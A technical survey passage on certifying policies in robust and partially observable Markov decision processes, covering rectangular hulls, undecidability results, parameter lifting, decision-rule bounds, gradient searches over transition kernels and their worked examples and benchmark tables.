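In the earlier example, where the two starting states have risks p and 1 − p, the worst-case risks are those of the coupled set if nature must choose p before it sees the starting state. If nature sees the state first, they are those of the s-rectangular hull. If it also sees the action, they are those of the (s,a)-rectangular hull.

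This holds more generally when nature sees the current state before it chooses. Each step uses only the transition probabilities at that state, and nature can switch to another kernel in U at the next step, so U's constraints across states never restrict it. Grand-Clément proves that the worst case for a stationary policy then equals its worst case over fixed kernels in a rectangular hull of U. The hull is s-rectangular if nature sees only the state, and (s,a)-rectangular if it also sees the action. He also proves that each version has an optimal stationary policy, because past observations give no information about what nature will do next.

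A learning agent can do badly against such an adversary. In the example with the good and bad states, the learning policy relies on its first observation forever, but a changing kernel can make that observation wrong from the second trip onward.

| What nature can do | Toss a coin every time | Learn from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Fix one of the two kernels | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| Switch after seeing the state | 2.37 | 0.45 |
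| Switch after seeing the state and action | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee of 4.29 therefore depends on the kernel staying fixed. Mannor and colleagues study a case between fixed and freely changing kernels, in which a budget limits how many times nature can deviate.

Giving nature more freedom often makes the computation easier. Li points out that if U is convex and a computer can quickly test whether a kernel belongs to it, dynamic programming finds the best policy in polynomial time against a nature that chooses after seeing the state. Li's hardness result for two kernels applies only when nature must commit in advance. A certificate against a changing kernel is also sound for a fixed one, but Raskin and Sankur object that such certificates are too pessimistic because they don't account for what the agent could learn from its observations.

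### When nature moves before it sees the state

If nature must choose the whole kernel before it sees the current state, links between states matter again. Nature knows the previous state and action, and the kernel it chose then, so it knows only how likely each current state is. Certification then becomes a POMDP for nature.

Let b be the list of these probabilities, which researchers call a belief. For a stationary policy π, the worst-case value W satisfies

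W(b) = min over P in U of Σ b(s) Σ π(s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ W(P(s, a)) ]

where the sums run over states and actions, and P(s, a) is the distribution over next states, which becomes nature's next belief. The equation resembles the robust Bellman equation, but it has a value for every possible belief instead of one for every state.

If U is a list of K kernels, every belief after the first step is a row of one of those kernels, so there are at most K|S||A| beliefs, plus the starting belief. With three kernels, 100 states and two actions, that is at most 601 beliefs. Certification then means solving an ordinary MDP of that size, with nature as the decision-maker, which takes polynomial time. If U contains infinitely many kernels, there may be infinitely many beliefs, and a computer generally has to approximate W.

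Nature can lower the return much further by changing the kernel at every step than by fixing it once, even if it cannot see the current state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process with two states earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. Nature chooses the probability that the next state will be the first one, whatever the current state is. If nature has to fix this probability once, the return with γ = 0.9 is at least 4.99. If it can change the probability at every step, it can make the process switch states every time, and the return is 0. Nature does not need to see the current state, because its last choice determined it.

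In this version, the agent's best policy may also depend on time. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the starting state is random but nature can work out every later state. The best stationary policy guarantees 3/10, while a policy that randomises differently at the first step guarantees 5/16.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Partial observation is a more serious obstacle when it affects the agent. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. The result holds even when the kernel is known and there are finitely many states and actions, but it assumes no discounting and no limit on the number of steps. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that it holds even if the agent observes nothing.

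A deterministic policy for a blind agent is a list of actions. The blind agent's model appears in computer science as the probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that reads a word and moves at random among finitely many states. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) describes the translation, in which each letter becomes an action and every state produces the same observation. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) traces the history of the undecidability proofs for these machines, including early ones by Nasu and Honda and by Claus.

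A short proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. In this puzzle, a player is given several types of tile, each with one word on top and another on the bottom. The player must determine whether tiles can be laid in a row, using each type any number of times, so that the top and bottom rows read the same. For example, a tile with 1 above 12 followed by a tile with 22 above 2 gives 122 in both rows. No algorithm can solve all such puzzles.

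To turn a puzzle into a POMDP, let each action lay one type of tile and let one further action stop the process. Assume that the words use only the digits 1 and 2. The process keeps a hidden bit for the top row, which is 1 with probability x. When a digit d is added to the row, the process

- leaves the bit unchanged with probability 1/3,
- sets it to 1 with probability d/3,
- and otherwise sets it to 0.

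This changes x to (x + d)/3, so x is the row read backwards as a fraction in base 3. The probability y of another hidden bit encodes the bottom row in the same way. The rows match exactly when x = y.

At the start, the process secretly picks one of three tests to apply when the agent stops. With probability 1/2, the agent succeeds if the top bit and the bottom bit are both 1. With probability 1/4, the process keeps two independent bits for the top row, and the agent succeeds unless both are 1. With probability 1/4, it does the same for the bottom row. The total probability of success is

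½xy + ¼(1 − x²) + ¼(1 − y²) = ½ − ¼(x − y)²

The success probability reaches 1/2 exactly when the rows match. If stopping before the first tile counts as failure, the agent can succeed with probability at least 1/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. In the example, stopping after the first tile gives x = 1/3 and y = 7/9, and the success probability is about 0.451. Adding the second tile makes x and y both equal to 25/27 and raises the probability to 1/2. Randomising cannot help, because it only averages the success probabilities of different lists of actions.

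The problem is hard even though the POMDP needs only about 15 hidden states, because there is no limit on the number of possible plans and no algorithm can search them all. In this version, a long row with a mismatch near its beginning can come extremely close to 1/2, so the proof doesn't settle whether an algorithm could find an approximate answer. Madani, Hanks and Condon used a construction by Condon and Richard Lipton that separates the two cases much more widely, so the approximate question is undecidable too.

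### What discounting and deadlines restore

With a discounted return, it is still undecidable whether the best policy reaches an exact threshold, but an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks go too far when they write that this is undecidable as well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step H adds at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.9, an algorithm can ignore everything after 66 steps and still find the best value to within 0.01. Increasing H eventually settles any threshold that differs from the best achievable value, but may never settle one that equals it.

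A deadline makes the exact question decidable. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) compares synthesis for a single known model with synthesis for a finite list of models, when the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the model.

| What the agent sees | One known model | Finite list of models |
|---|---|---|
| The state at every step | in P | PSPACE-complete |
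| The state at random times, otherwise nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A partial signal | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

When the true model is one of a given list, planning is harder for an agent that sees every state than for a blind one. The observations are evidence about which model is true, so the agent's plan may need a separate branch for every possible history. A blind agent gets no such evidence, and if the model is picked at random, it faces another blind MDP. Bovy and colleagues use this to show that the blind problem stays in NP. They also show that uncertainty about the observations alone can make the problem PSPACE-complete, for example when the models differ only in how often they reveal the state.

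Fixing a limit on the agent's memory in advance is another way to restore decidability. For POMDPs, limit-sure reachability is undecidable in general but NP-complete for small-memory policies (*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, 2024). Requiring only finite memory may not be enough. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) proves that it is undecidable whether some finite-memory policy keeps the long-run average reward above 1/2 with probability 1.

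Policies without memory can still be hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come close to the best stationary policy for a POMDP. Bovy and colleagues prove that, with a finite list of models, finding a policy that uses only the current state and the time is ∃ℝ-complete, even if the agent sees every state. The same action probabilities must meet a threshold under several models at once, which leads to a system of polynomial inequalities.

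All these obstacles concern finding a policy. If the agent already has a policy with finite memory, an engineer can treat each combination of a state and a memory setting as a single state and certify the policy against each model in turn. With 1,000 states, 50 memory settings and ten models, this means solving ten systems of 50,000 linear equations each, whether or not the agent can see the state.

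## Approximations that keep the guarantee valid

When the exact worst case over an uncertainty set U is too hard to compute, an engineer can certify a policy over a larger set H that contains U and is easier to handle. The robust value over H is never higher than over U, so the check is sound. It is not complete, because the bad kernel behind a failed check may lie outside U. A failure therefore doesn't show that the policy is unsafe over U, which would require finding a bad kernel in U itself.

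Any number that provably lies at or below the robust value is a valid bound, and enlarging the set is only one way to get one. Unless P = NP, no fast method can be both sound and complete for every coupled set, so the main practical concern is how pessimistic a sound method is.

### The price of treating linked steps as independent

Suppose a robot arm moves ten parts, gripping and then releasing each one. A tighter grip drops fewer parts but sticks more often on release. A grip fails with probability q and a release with probability 0.02 − q, where q is fixed but unknown and can be anything from 0 to 0.02. The arm moves one part without a failure with probability

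(1 − q)(0.98 + q) = 0.98 + q(0.02 − q)

This is lowest, at 0.98, when q is 0 or 0.02. The worst-case risk of a failure somewhere in the ten parts is therefore 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3%. The risk hardly depends on q, since it is still 18.2% at q = 0.01.

The rectangular hull allows each of the 20 steps to fail with probability 0.02, which gives a risk of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33.2%. The arm stays within the 20% risk limit for every q, but the hull's bound is too high to certify it. The kernel that causes the rejection combines q = 0.02 for grips with q = 0 for releases, and no gripper can have both values at once.

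While the risks are small, the hull overstates them by a factor of about two here, because two kinds of step share a total of 0.02. If ten kinds of step shared that total, the factor would be about ten.

### Building the hull

The hull gives each state-action pair every distribution that the pair has under some kernel in U, after which the methods for rectangular sets apply. If the kernel depends linearly on parameters ξ from a polytope Ξ, nobody needs to write out the hull. The worst average value of the next state is

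min over ξ in Ξ of Σ P_ξ(s, a, s′) V(s′)

which is a small linear program. The pessimism comes from solving it separately for each pair, so that each pair can have a different ξ.

The s-rectangular hull can be tighter than the (s,a)-rectangular hull for policies that randomise. The two give the same answer for a deterministic policy, since only one action per state matters. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of s-rectangular sets, each round of value iteration reduces to a few highly structured projection problems.

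The hull loses nothing for factor models whose rewards do not depend on the next state, but in other cases the loss can be large. Tirinzoni, Petrik and colleagues (2018), in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that rectangular sets often produce overly conservative policies in practice. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, compared several ways of building a rectangular set from the same data and found that the choice greatly affects how conservative the policies are.

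One of their examples is a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a command gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. The usual approach estimates an interval for each such probability from its own data. A position that the rover rarely visits then gets a wide interval, even if data from other positions have already pinned down both reliabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues narrow the intervals as follows:

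1. Estimate an interval for each distinct formula, pooling the data from all transitions that share it.
2. Keep only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals at once. If the formulas are linear, these values form a polytope.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each formula over the polytope, using two linear programs per formula.
4. Use the new intervals in an ordinary interval MDP.

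The resulting set contains the rectangular hull, so the guarantee can be more pessimistic, but value iteration on the set takes much less computation. A cruder option is to put a box around the polytope, with separate limits for each parameter, and derive the intervals from the box.

The table shows bounds, computed from 100,000 simulated runs, on the value of the policy that is best for the true model. The lower bound is the certified value. All the sets contain the true model with at least 99.9% confidence, and each method had a two-hour time limit.

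| Model | States | Separate intervals | Box around the parameters | Narrowed intervals | Rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 294,458 | 0.628–0.920 | 0.550–0.928 | 0.754–0.850 | 0.769–0.838 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 0–0.877 | 0.044–0.922 | 0.599–0.635 | timeout |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 17.5–263 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 | 56.5–65.5 |
| Engagement | 19,994 | 39.1–45.4 | 24–687 | 41.3–43.8 | 41.3–43.8 |
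| Parallel betting | 151,556 | 13–110 | 25.4–31.7 | timeout | timeout |

For the rover, separate intervals certify nothing, while the narrowed ones certify a success probability of 0.599 from the same data. The narrowed intervals took 38 minutes, compared with 36 for the separate ones. Schnitzer and colleagues did not compute the exact worst case over the coupled set. If the true model lies in that set, the exact worst case cannot exceed the policy's true success probability and is at most 0.635, so the bound from the narrowed intervals is at most 0.036 too low.

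The timeouts have different causes. The parallel betting model has 185,209 distinct formulas, each of which needs two linear programs. The hull needs a linear program for every state-action pair in every round of value iteration. Listing the corners of the polytope in advance avoids these programs and works well for the betting game, which has two parameters, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

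The polytope is empty when no parameter values satisfy all the intervals. If the model is correct, this happens with probability at most 0.1%. An empty polytope is therefore strong evidence that the assumed links between transitions are wrong, an error that separate intervals would not reveal.

### Bounds that vary with the parameters

The linear program for rectangular sets assigns each state a single value that must be valid under every kernel. In the robot arm, the risk just before a release is 0.02 − q, but a single number has to be 0.02 to cover every q. The decision-rule approximation of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem avoids some of this pessimism by letting each value depend linearly on the parameters:

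v(s, ξ) = w(s) + W(s) · ξ

The computer searches for numbers w(s) and vectors W(s) such that, for every state s and every ξ in Ξ,

v(s, ξ) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P_ξ(s, π(s), s′) v(s′, ξ)

The substitution argument for the robust Bellman equation, applied to each ξ separately, shows that v(s₀, ξ) never exceeds the policy's true value under ξ. The minimum of v(s₀, ξ) over Ξ is therefore a valid lower bound on the robust value. Setting W to zero gives the hull's bound, so the best linear rule gives a bound at least as tight.

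For the robot arm, linear rules give the exact answer. Because the quantity here is a risk, the rules must be upper bounds and the inequalities are reversed. Before the last release, the rule 0.02 − q gives the exact risk. Before the last grip, the true risk is 0.02 − q(0.02 − q), which is never above 0.02, so the constant 0.02 is a valid rule. Repeating this backwards through the other nine parts gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, which meets the 20% limit.

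The right-hand side of the inequality multiplies two expressions that depend on ξ, so it is quadratic in ξ. Checking a quadratic inequality over a polytope can be hard, so the method replaces it with a stronger condition and checks that condition by conic programming, an extension of linear programming. Wiesemann and colleagues describe the resulting programs as tractable and of moderate size.

A later version of *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* warns that the approximation is accurate only for small uncertainty sets. A smooth function is nearly a straight line over a short range, and halving that range cuts the error to about a quarter, but the error can reach its maximum over a long range.

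For example, linear rules cannot certify any risk below 100% for the earlier process built from a 3-SAT formula when each clause contains three different variables, even for formulas where the true worst case is below 1%. That process has an unknown number ξⱼ for each variable, and an accident happens only if two tosses of a randomly chosen coin agree in every round. If every ξⱼ is 1/2, changing one of them to 0 or 1 keeps every clause's inequality true, because the other two literals still add up to 1. At both of these points the two tosses of coin j are certain to agree, so in the last round a valid rule must give that coin a risk of at least 1 at both. A linear rule must then also give it a risk of at least 1 halfway between them, where every ξⱼ is 1/2. The same holds for every coin and, working backwards, for every round.

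Polynomials of higher degree can follow the true values more closely. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) uses them for models with continuous states, such as a random walk along an interval. It treats the parameters u as a fixed part of the state. A typical safety certificate is a function f(u, s) that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not increase from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of f at the start.

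Mallik and Žikelić fix the general form of the polynomial and find its coefficients with an SMT solver, a program that looks for solutions to logical combinations of constraints. If the solver finds them, the certificate covers every parameter value in the region. When their method also constructs a policy, the policy may depend on the parameters, so it suits an agent that will learn them before it acts.

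### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting, which Tim Quatmann and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts with a pessimistic bound and improves it by dividing the range of the parameters. It works on parametric Markov chains, so it certifies a fixed policy. Jansen, Junges and Katoen's survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) describes the basic step, which gives each state its own copy of every parameter and turns the choice of values into the actions of an ordinary MDP. The full procedure is a loop:

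1. Take a region, meaning a box of parameter values, and separate the copies.
2. Compute the highest risk in the separated model.
3. If this is within the limit, the whole region is safe.
4. Otherwise, try some parameter values from the region in the original model. If one of them exceeds the limit, the policy is unsafe.
5. If none does, split the region and repeat the procedure for each part.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the risk is p(1 − p)q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true worst case is 17.5%, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. If the two occurrences of p can take different values, the bound rises to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29.4%, so the first check can't prove that the risk stays below a limit of 20%. Splitting the range at p = 0.4 gives a bound of 19.6% for the lower part, which passes, and 25.2% for the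 upper part, which must be split into at least three pieces. The proof therefore takes at least six checks. The first check would also fail for a limit of 15%, but in that case the policy is unsafe, because its risk at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7 exceeds the limit.

For the robot arm, splitting the range of q into equal pieces gives these bounds:

| Pieces | Certified risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% |
| 2 | 26.1% |
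| 4 | 22.3% |
| 8 | 20.3% |
| 16 | 19.3% |

Each doubling of the number of pieces roughly halves the distance to the true worst case of 18.3%, and ten pieces are enough to verify the 20% limit. In principle, splitting removes the hull's incompleteness. Heck and colleagues note that the loop always ends with an answer unless the worst case exactly equals the limit.

A method that divides the parameter space is not necessarily sound. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also searches by dividing boxes, but its guarantee is statistical and does not cover every parameter value.

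A single state can also make the original form of parameter lifting slow. If the probabilities of moving from one state to n others depend on n − 1 parameters, the method gives nature 2ⁿ⁻¹ actions there, one for each combination of the parameters' extreme values. Heck and colleagues replace these actions with an interval for each transition. In their test, the original method took 126 seconds for n = 23 and ran out of memory at n = 24, while theirs took under a second for every n up to 32.

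### Merging steps first

Another remedy is to rewrite the model so that separating the copies introduces less error. In the robot arm, each grip and the release after it can become a single step that fails with probability 0.02 − q(0.02 − q), which lies between 0.0199 and 0.02 for every q. One check then gives the exact worst-case risk for ten such steps, 18.3%, without any splitting.

Heck and colleagues automate this idea. Their algorithm searches for cycle-free parts of the model where several transitions depend on the same parameter, and replaces each part with direct transitions to the states where it ends. The new transition probabilities can be long polynomials, and one in a test had 397 terms. When finding a polynomial's exact range would take too long, the algorithm computes a slightly wider range, which keeps the result sound.

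The algorithm never reorders different parameters along a path, because doing so can loosen the bounds. In one example, two orderings of the same model have identical true risks, but separating the copies gives a range of 0.33 to 0.55 for one and 0.22 to 0.66 for the other.

Heck and colleagues tested how close their method could get to the true worst case. For each model, they used an optimiser to find the worst parameter values they could, then ran the method to prove that no values in the region were worse by more than a small margin. With a margin of 0.001%, an 18-parameter model of a refuelling problem needed 2.3 million boxes and 256 seconds without merging, but one box and 0.02 seconds with it. A model with 100 parameters and about 10,000 states took about one second.

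Merging can also slow the method down. For a circuit model with two parameters and about 250,000 states, the method took 66 seconds without merging and did not finish within an hour with merging.

### Exact search

Parameter lifting is a form of branch and bound, a general technique that computes a bound for a region, discards the region if the bound is good enough, and otherwise divides it. A global optimisation solver can use the same loop with bounds that keep some of the coupling. It treats the parameters and the state values as variables and replaces each product z = xy with linear inequalities that hold throughout the region. The standard choice, the McCormick envelope, consists of four inequalities. The two upper ones are

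z ≤ x_max · y + y_min · x − x_max · y_min

z ≤ x_min · y + y_max · x − x_min · y_max

For the robot on the wet floor, the risk is p(1 − p), so x = p and y = 1 − p. Over the full range of p, the inequalities become z ≤ 1 − p and z ≤ p, which together limit the risk to 1/2. Treating the two patches as independent gives 1, and the truth is 1/4. After one split at p = 1/2, the first inequality for the lower half becomes

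z ≤ ½(1 − p) + ½p − ¼ = ¼

and the second gives the same limit for the upper half. One split therefore gives the exact answer, while parameter lifting on the same two halves still gives 1/2. Schnitzer and colleagues use these envelopes in a more limited way, to build their sets when the transition probabilities are polynomials rather than linear formulas.

Solvers for real arithmetic can answer the question exactly, even when the worst case equals the limit. But Heck and colleagues consider parameter lifting the only viable approach for anything beyond toy examples. Computing the risk as an explicit formula in the parameters would also give an exact answer, but the formula can be exponentially long. The solver in Mallik and Žikelić's method solves an easier problem because it only has to find one valid certificate, which need not be tight.

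### Does NP-hardness matter in practice?

One objection to the hardness results is that engineers rarely meet the hardest instances, and many of the experiments support it. Schnitzer and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a rover model with 1.7 million states, and Heck and colleagues solved a model with 100 parameters in a second. Heck and colleagues also treated 16 yes-or-no design choices for a power-management controller as parameters, which let them check 65,536 designs together in 0.62 seconds, compared with 698.5 seconds one at a time. For systems in which events happen in continuous time, *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) reports a conclusive answer on every benchmark, usually within a second.

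In the same experiments, with a margin of 0.01%, Heck and colleagues' method ran out of memory on a model with only 22 states and three parameters, with or without merging. It also ran out of memory on one region of a five-parameter version of the model that it had solved with 100 parameters. Neither the number of states nor the number of parameters reliably predicts difficulty.

Accuracy matters a great deal. The results for a protocol that sends data over an unreliable channel, with 330 states and four parameters that range from 0 to 0.8, were as follows without merging:

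| Margin | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,685 | 1.1 seconds |
| 0.01% | 7,034,485 | 31 minutes |
| 0.001% | – | out of memory |

Increasing the accuracy a hundredfold required about 1,240 times as many boxes. Dividing all four ranges a hundred times more finely would have required 100 million times as many. The loop uses far fewer because it needs small boxes only where the risk comes close to the limit.

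We can't infer from these results what share of real systems would be easy to certify. Heck and colleagues chose instances that at least one version of their method could solve within an hour, which favours success. They also set most of the limits extremely close to the true worst case, which makes the tests harder than checking most safety requirements.

Running time still grows exponentially when many parameters matter at once and the safety limit is only slightly above the true worst case. Suppose each of the robot arm's ten parts has its own unknown q, because the parts have different surfaces. The true worst case is still 18.3%. The table shows how many boxes parameter lifting needs if it divides each range into equal pieces and does not merge any steps.

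| Risk limit | One q for all parts | A separate q for each part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 59,049 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 billion |
| 18.5% | 79 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |

Choosing the boxes more cleverly would not help much. With a limit of 20%, the sides of a box that passes can average at most about 0.0022 in length, so covering all the possibilities takes at least four billion boxes.

Merging each grip with its release reduces all six entries to a single check, so this example is hard only for methods that don't use its structure. Merging works because each q affects only two neighbouring steps. In the 3-SAT process, every variable can appear in many clauses, and unless P = NP, no way of rewriting the model can make all such cases easy.

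## Methods that can miss the worst case

Searching U for bad kernels gives an upper bound on a policy's robust value, whereas enlarging U gives a lower bound. The search can therefore prove that a policy is unsafe by finding a kernel under which the policy misses its threshold. If it finds none, either the policy is safe or the search missed a bad kernel. Finding none certifies safety only if there is a proof that the search is global, meaning that it always comes close to the true worst case.

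Engineers can still run both methods to bound the worst-case risk from above and below. Suppose an analysis over a larger set shows that the risk is at most 22%, and a search finds a kernel with a risk of 18%. The policy then meets a limit of 25% and fails a limit of 15%, while a limit of 20% remains undecided.

### Local search over kernels

The return changes smoothly with the kernel, so nature can worsen it a little at a time. Mengmeng Li, Daniel Kuhn and Tobias Sutter use this idea in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*. They measure costs instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest cost. For a fixed policy, their local search repeats these steps:

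1. Compute the gradient, which tells how fast the cost would change with each transition probability.
2. Find the kernel in U that would raise the cost most if the gradient stayed constant. For a polytope this takes one linear program, even if U is coupled.
3. Move part of the way towards that kernel.
4. Stop when the predicted increase is at most ε.

If each step of the process costs between 0 and 1, every move raises the total by at least ε²(1 − γ)⁴/(8γ²). The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the search ends within

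8γ² / (ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

moves. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 6.5 billion. The number of unknown parameters does not appear in the bound, although it makes each move slower.

A local search for the worst case stops when no small change to the transition kernel would do much more harm, but a distant kernel might. Suppose an accident happens if two tosses of the same coin agree, and the coin's unknown probability of heads, p, lies between 0 and 0.8. The risk is p² + (1 − p)². A search that starts at p = 0.6 finds that the risk rises with p, so it moves up to 0.8 and stops there with a risk of 0.68. An engineer who relied on this result and had a risk limit of 0.7 would approve the policy, even though an accident is certain at p = 0.

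Li and colleagues prove a limit on this error. The true worst-case cost exceeds the cost found by at most

D(2ε + N)

where N is the extra increase that nature could predict in step 2 if it could use the whole s-rectangular hull of U. D is the largest ratio between how often the process visits a state under one kernel in the hull and under another. If U is s-rectangular, N is zero and the search is global.

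For coupled sets, adding D(2ε + N) to the cost found gives a bound that is sound but not useful. The proof limits the distance to the worst case over the hull, so the bound can never be tighter than that worst case, which dynamic programming computes directly. The theorem also assumes that the process can reach every state from every other under every kernel in the hull, which is false in safety models that treat an accident as a dead end.

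### Adding noise to the search

A search can escape from a poor stopping point if it sometimes moves in a random direction. The second method of Li and colleagues, projected Langevin dynamics, updates the unknown parameters ξ by

ξ ← nearest point in Ξ to ξ + η · gradient + √(2η/κ) · w

Here Ξ is the set of permitted parameters, η is the step size, w is a fresh vector of standard normal noise and κ controls the strength of the noise. With small steps, the search eventually visits each point with a density roughly proportional to exp(κ × cost). In the coin example with κ = 20, the density at p = 0 is about 600 times that at p = 0.8. A larger κ concentrates the search more on the worst case but makes it slower to leave a wrong answer.

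This method is global in expectation. If κ is large enough, the average cost of the final kernel is within ε of the worst case after a number of steps of the order of

exp(c · qᵇ) / εᵃ

where q is the number of unknown parameters, a is greater than 4, and b is greater than 1. Exponential growth in q is what one would expect, given that certification is NP-hard.

A bound on the average also limits the chance of a bad run. By Markov's inequality, a long enough run ends within 2ε of the worst case with probability at least 1/2, so the best of ten independent runs does so with probability above 99.9%. An engineer could use this as a statistical certificate if they knew how long each run had to be, but the theorem doesn't provide that length because it leaves a, b, c and the other constants unspecified.

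### What the searches found

Li and colleagues compared the two searches on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent moves at random. The penalty per step is 10 in one corner, 0 in the opposite corner and 0.2 elsewhere. The uncertainty set was an ellipsoid over 2,400 unknown probabilities. The randomised search took 100 steps per run, and the times below are averages over 20 runs.

| Size of the set | Local search | Randomised search |
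|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 499 seconds | 358 seconds |
| 0.1 | 851 seconds | 310 seconds |
| 1 | 949 seconds | 429 seconds |
| 10 | 1,950 seconds | 371 seconds |

For sets of size below about 1, the randomised search found higher costs than the local search, so the local search had missed the worst case. The difference reached 80% on 2 × 2 grids. For larger sets the two searches agreed, probably because a very large ellipsoid contains nearly every possible kernel, and the set of all kernels is rectangular. The experiment doesn't show how close the randomised search came to the worst case on the smaller sets, because no exact answer was available for comparison.

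Li and colleagues also used the randomised search in an actor-critic algorithm to find policies. The "critic" looks for a bad kernel for the current policy, and the "actor" then adjusts the policy to lower the cost under that kernel. They tested the algorithm on the problem of deciding when to repair a machine with ten states. They estimated the uncertainty set from simulated data and compared the results with the decision-rule approximation of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. The best possible cost under the true kernel was 5.98.

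| Unknown parameters | Observations | Actor-critic | Decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 6.02 | 6.04–6.06 |
| 25 | 500 | 6.48–8.40 | 13.44–19.29 |
| 25 | 5,000 | 6.23–6.49 | 6.50–6.64 |

The ranges cover four confidence levels for the set, from 80% to 99%. With many unknowns and little data, the actor-critic policies had much lower cost under the true kernel than the decision rules did, but only the decision rules give a valid bound on the worst case.

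### A local optimum with two kernels

Li and colleagues claim that the actor-critic algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to find a policy within ε of the best if the critic is accurate enough. The proof relies on gradient dominance (or subgradient dominance where the cost has kinks), which means that a policy no small change can improve is the best policy overall. Ordinary MDPs have this property if the process can start in every state.

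In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues proved that robust MDPs do not have it in general. Their counterexample has γ = 0.9, three states, two actions and only two kernels:

- Under the first kernel, action a leads to state 1 from both state 1 and state 2. Action b leads from state 1 to a costly state but keeps the process in state 2. Leaving the costly state costs 1 and leads to state 2.
- Under the second kernel, states 1 and 2 swap roles.

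The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.45 each, and in the costly state with probability 0.1. Always taking a is best, since the process then never returns to the costly state. Always taking b sends it there at most once more. But if the agent mixes the actions, a keeps moving the process out of its safe state and b then sends it to the costly one. The table gives the worst-case cost when the agent takes a with the same probability in both states.

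| Probability of a | 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 0.505 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

An agent that starts with "always b" must accept a higher cost before it can reach the better policy. Changing the action in only one state does not help, because it lowers the cost slightly under one kernel but raises it a lot under the other. Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient descent with a small step size η stays within 3η of "always b" forever.

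The false proofs fail at policies where several kernels tie for the worst. There, the method may follow any weighted average of the tied kernels' gradients, and an average can be zero even though none of the gradients is, as with 1 and −1. Kitamura and others overlooked this difference in an earlier paper. Li and colleagues make a similar mistake in their proof when they infer from a small average that one of the gradients is small. Their bound of 1/ε⁴ rounds therefore has no valid proof for coupled sets in general. The results about searching for kernels still hold, because the policy is fixed in that search.

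No other fast method can avoid this problem in every case. For a finite list of kernels, Kitamura and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a stationary policy within ε of the best for any ε below γ³/(2(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 3.6, on a scale where costs run from 0 to 10. Raskin and Sankur's proof for two kernels had left open the possibility of fast, coarse approximations. The new result rules them out for stationary policies and longer lists, unless P = NP.

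A robot may also have to keep several quantities, such as its accident risk and energy use, within safety limits under every kernel. Kitamura and colleagues show that deciding whether any stationary policy satisfies a list of such limits is NP-hard, even if the uncertain transitions are (s,a)-rectangular.

### When gradient descent does find the best policy

Subgradient dominance holds if the process can start in any state and one of two conditions is true for every policy. Either only one transition kernel is worst, or one of the kernels tied for worst gives every action in every state at least as high a cost as the others do. The same changes to the policy would then help under all the tied kernels.

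These conditions cover (s,a)-rectangular sets, the factor models of Goyal and Grand-Clément, and models where only the costs are uncertain. Whether all s-rectangular sets have the property is an open problem, but dynamic programming can solve those either way. Even where the property holds, the proven bound on the number of steps contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9.

An engineer can also make the worst kernel unique by subtracting from each kernel's cost a penalty that grows with its distance from an estimated kernel. A large enough quadratic penalty works for every convex set, coupled or not. But the penalty also lowers the scores of some harmful kernels, so the penalised worst-case cost can be lower than the true one. It becomes a sound bound only after the engineer adds back the largest penalty for any kernel in U.

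### Sampling kernels

Testing randomly chosen kernels gives a guarantee of another sort. Suppose an engineer draws N kernels independently from some distribution over U, and the policy stays within its limit under all of them. If more than a fraction ε of kernels violated the limit, all N draws would pass with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. Making this at most β requires

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

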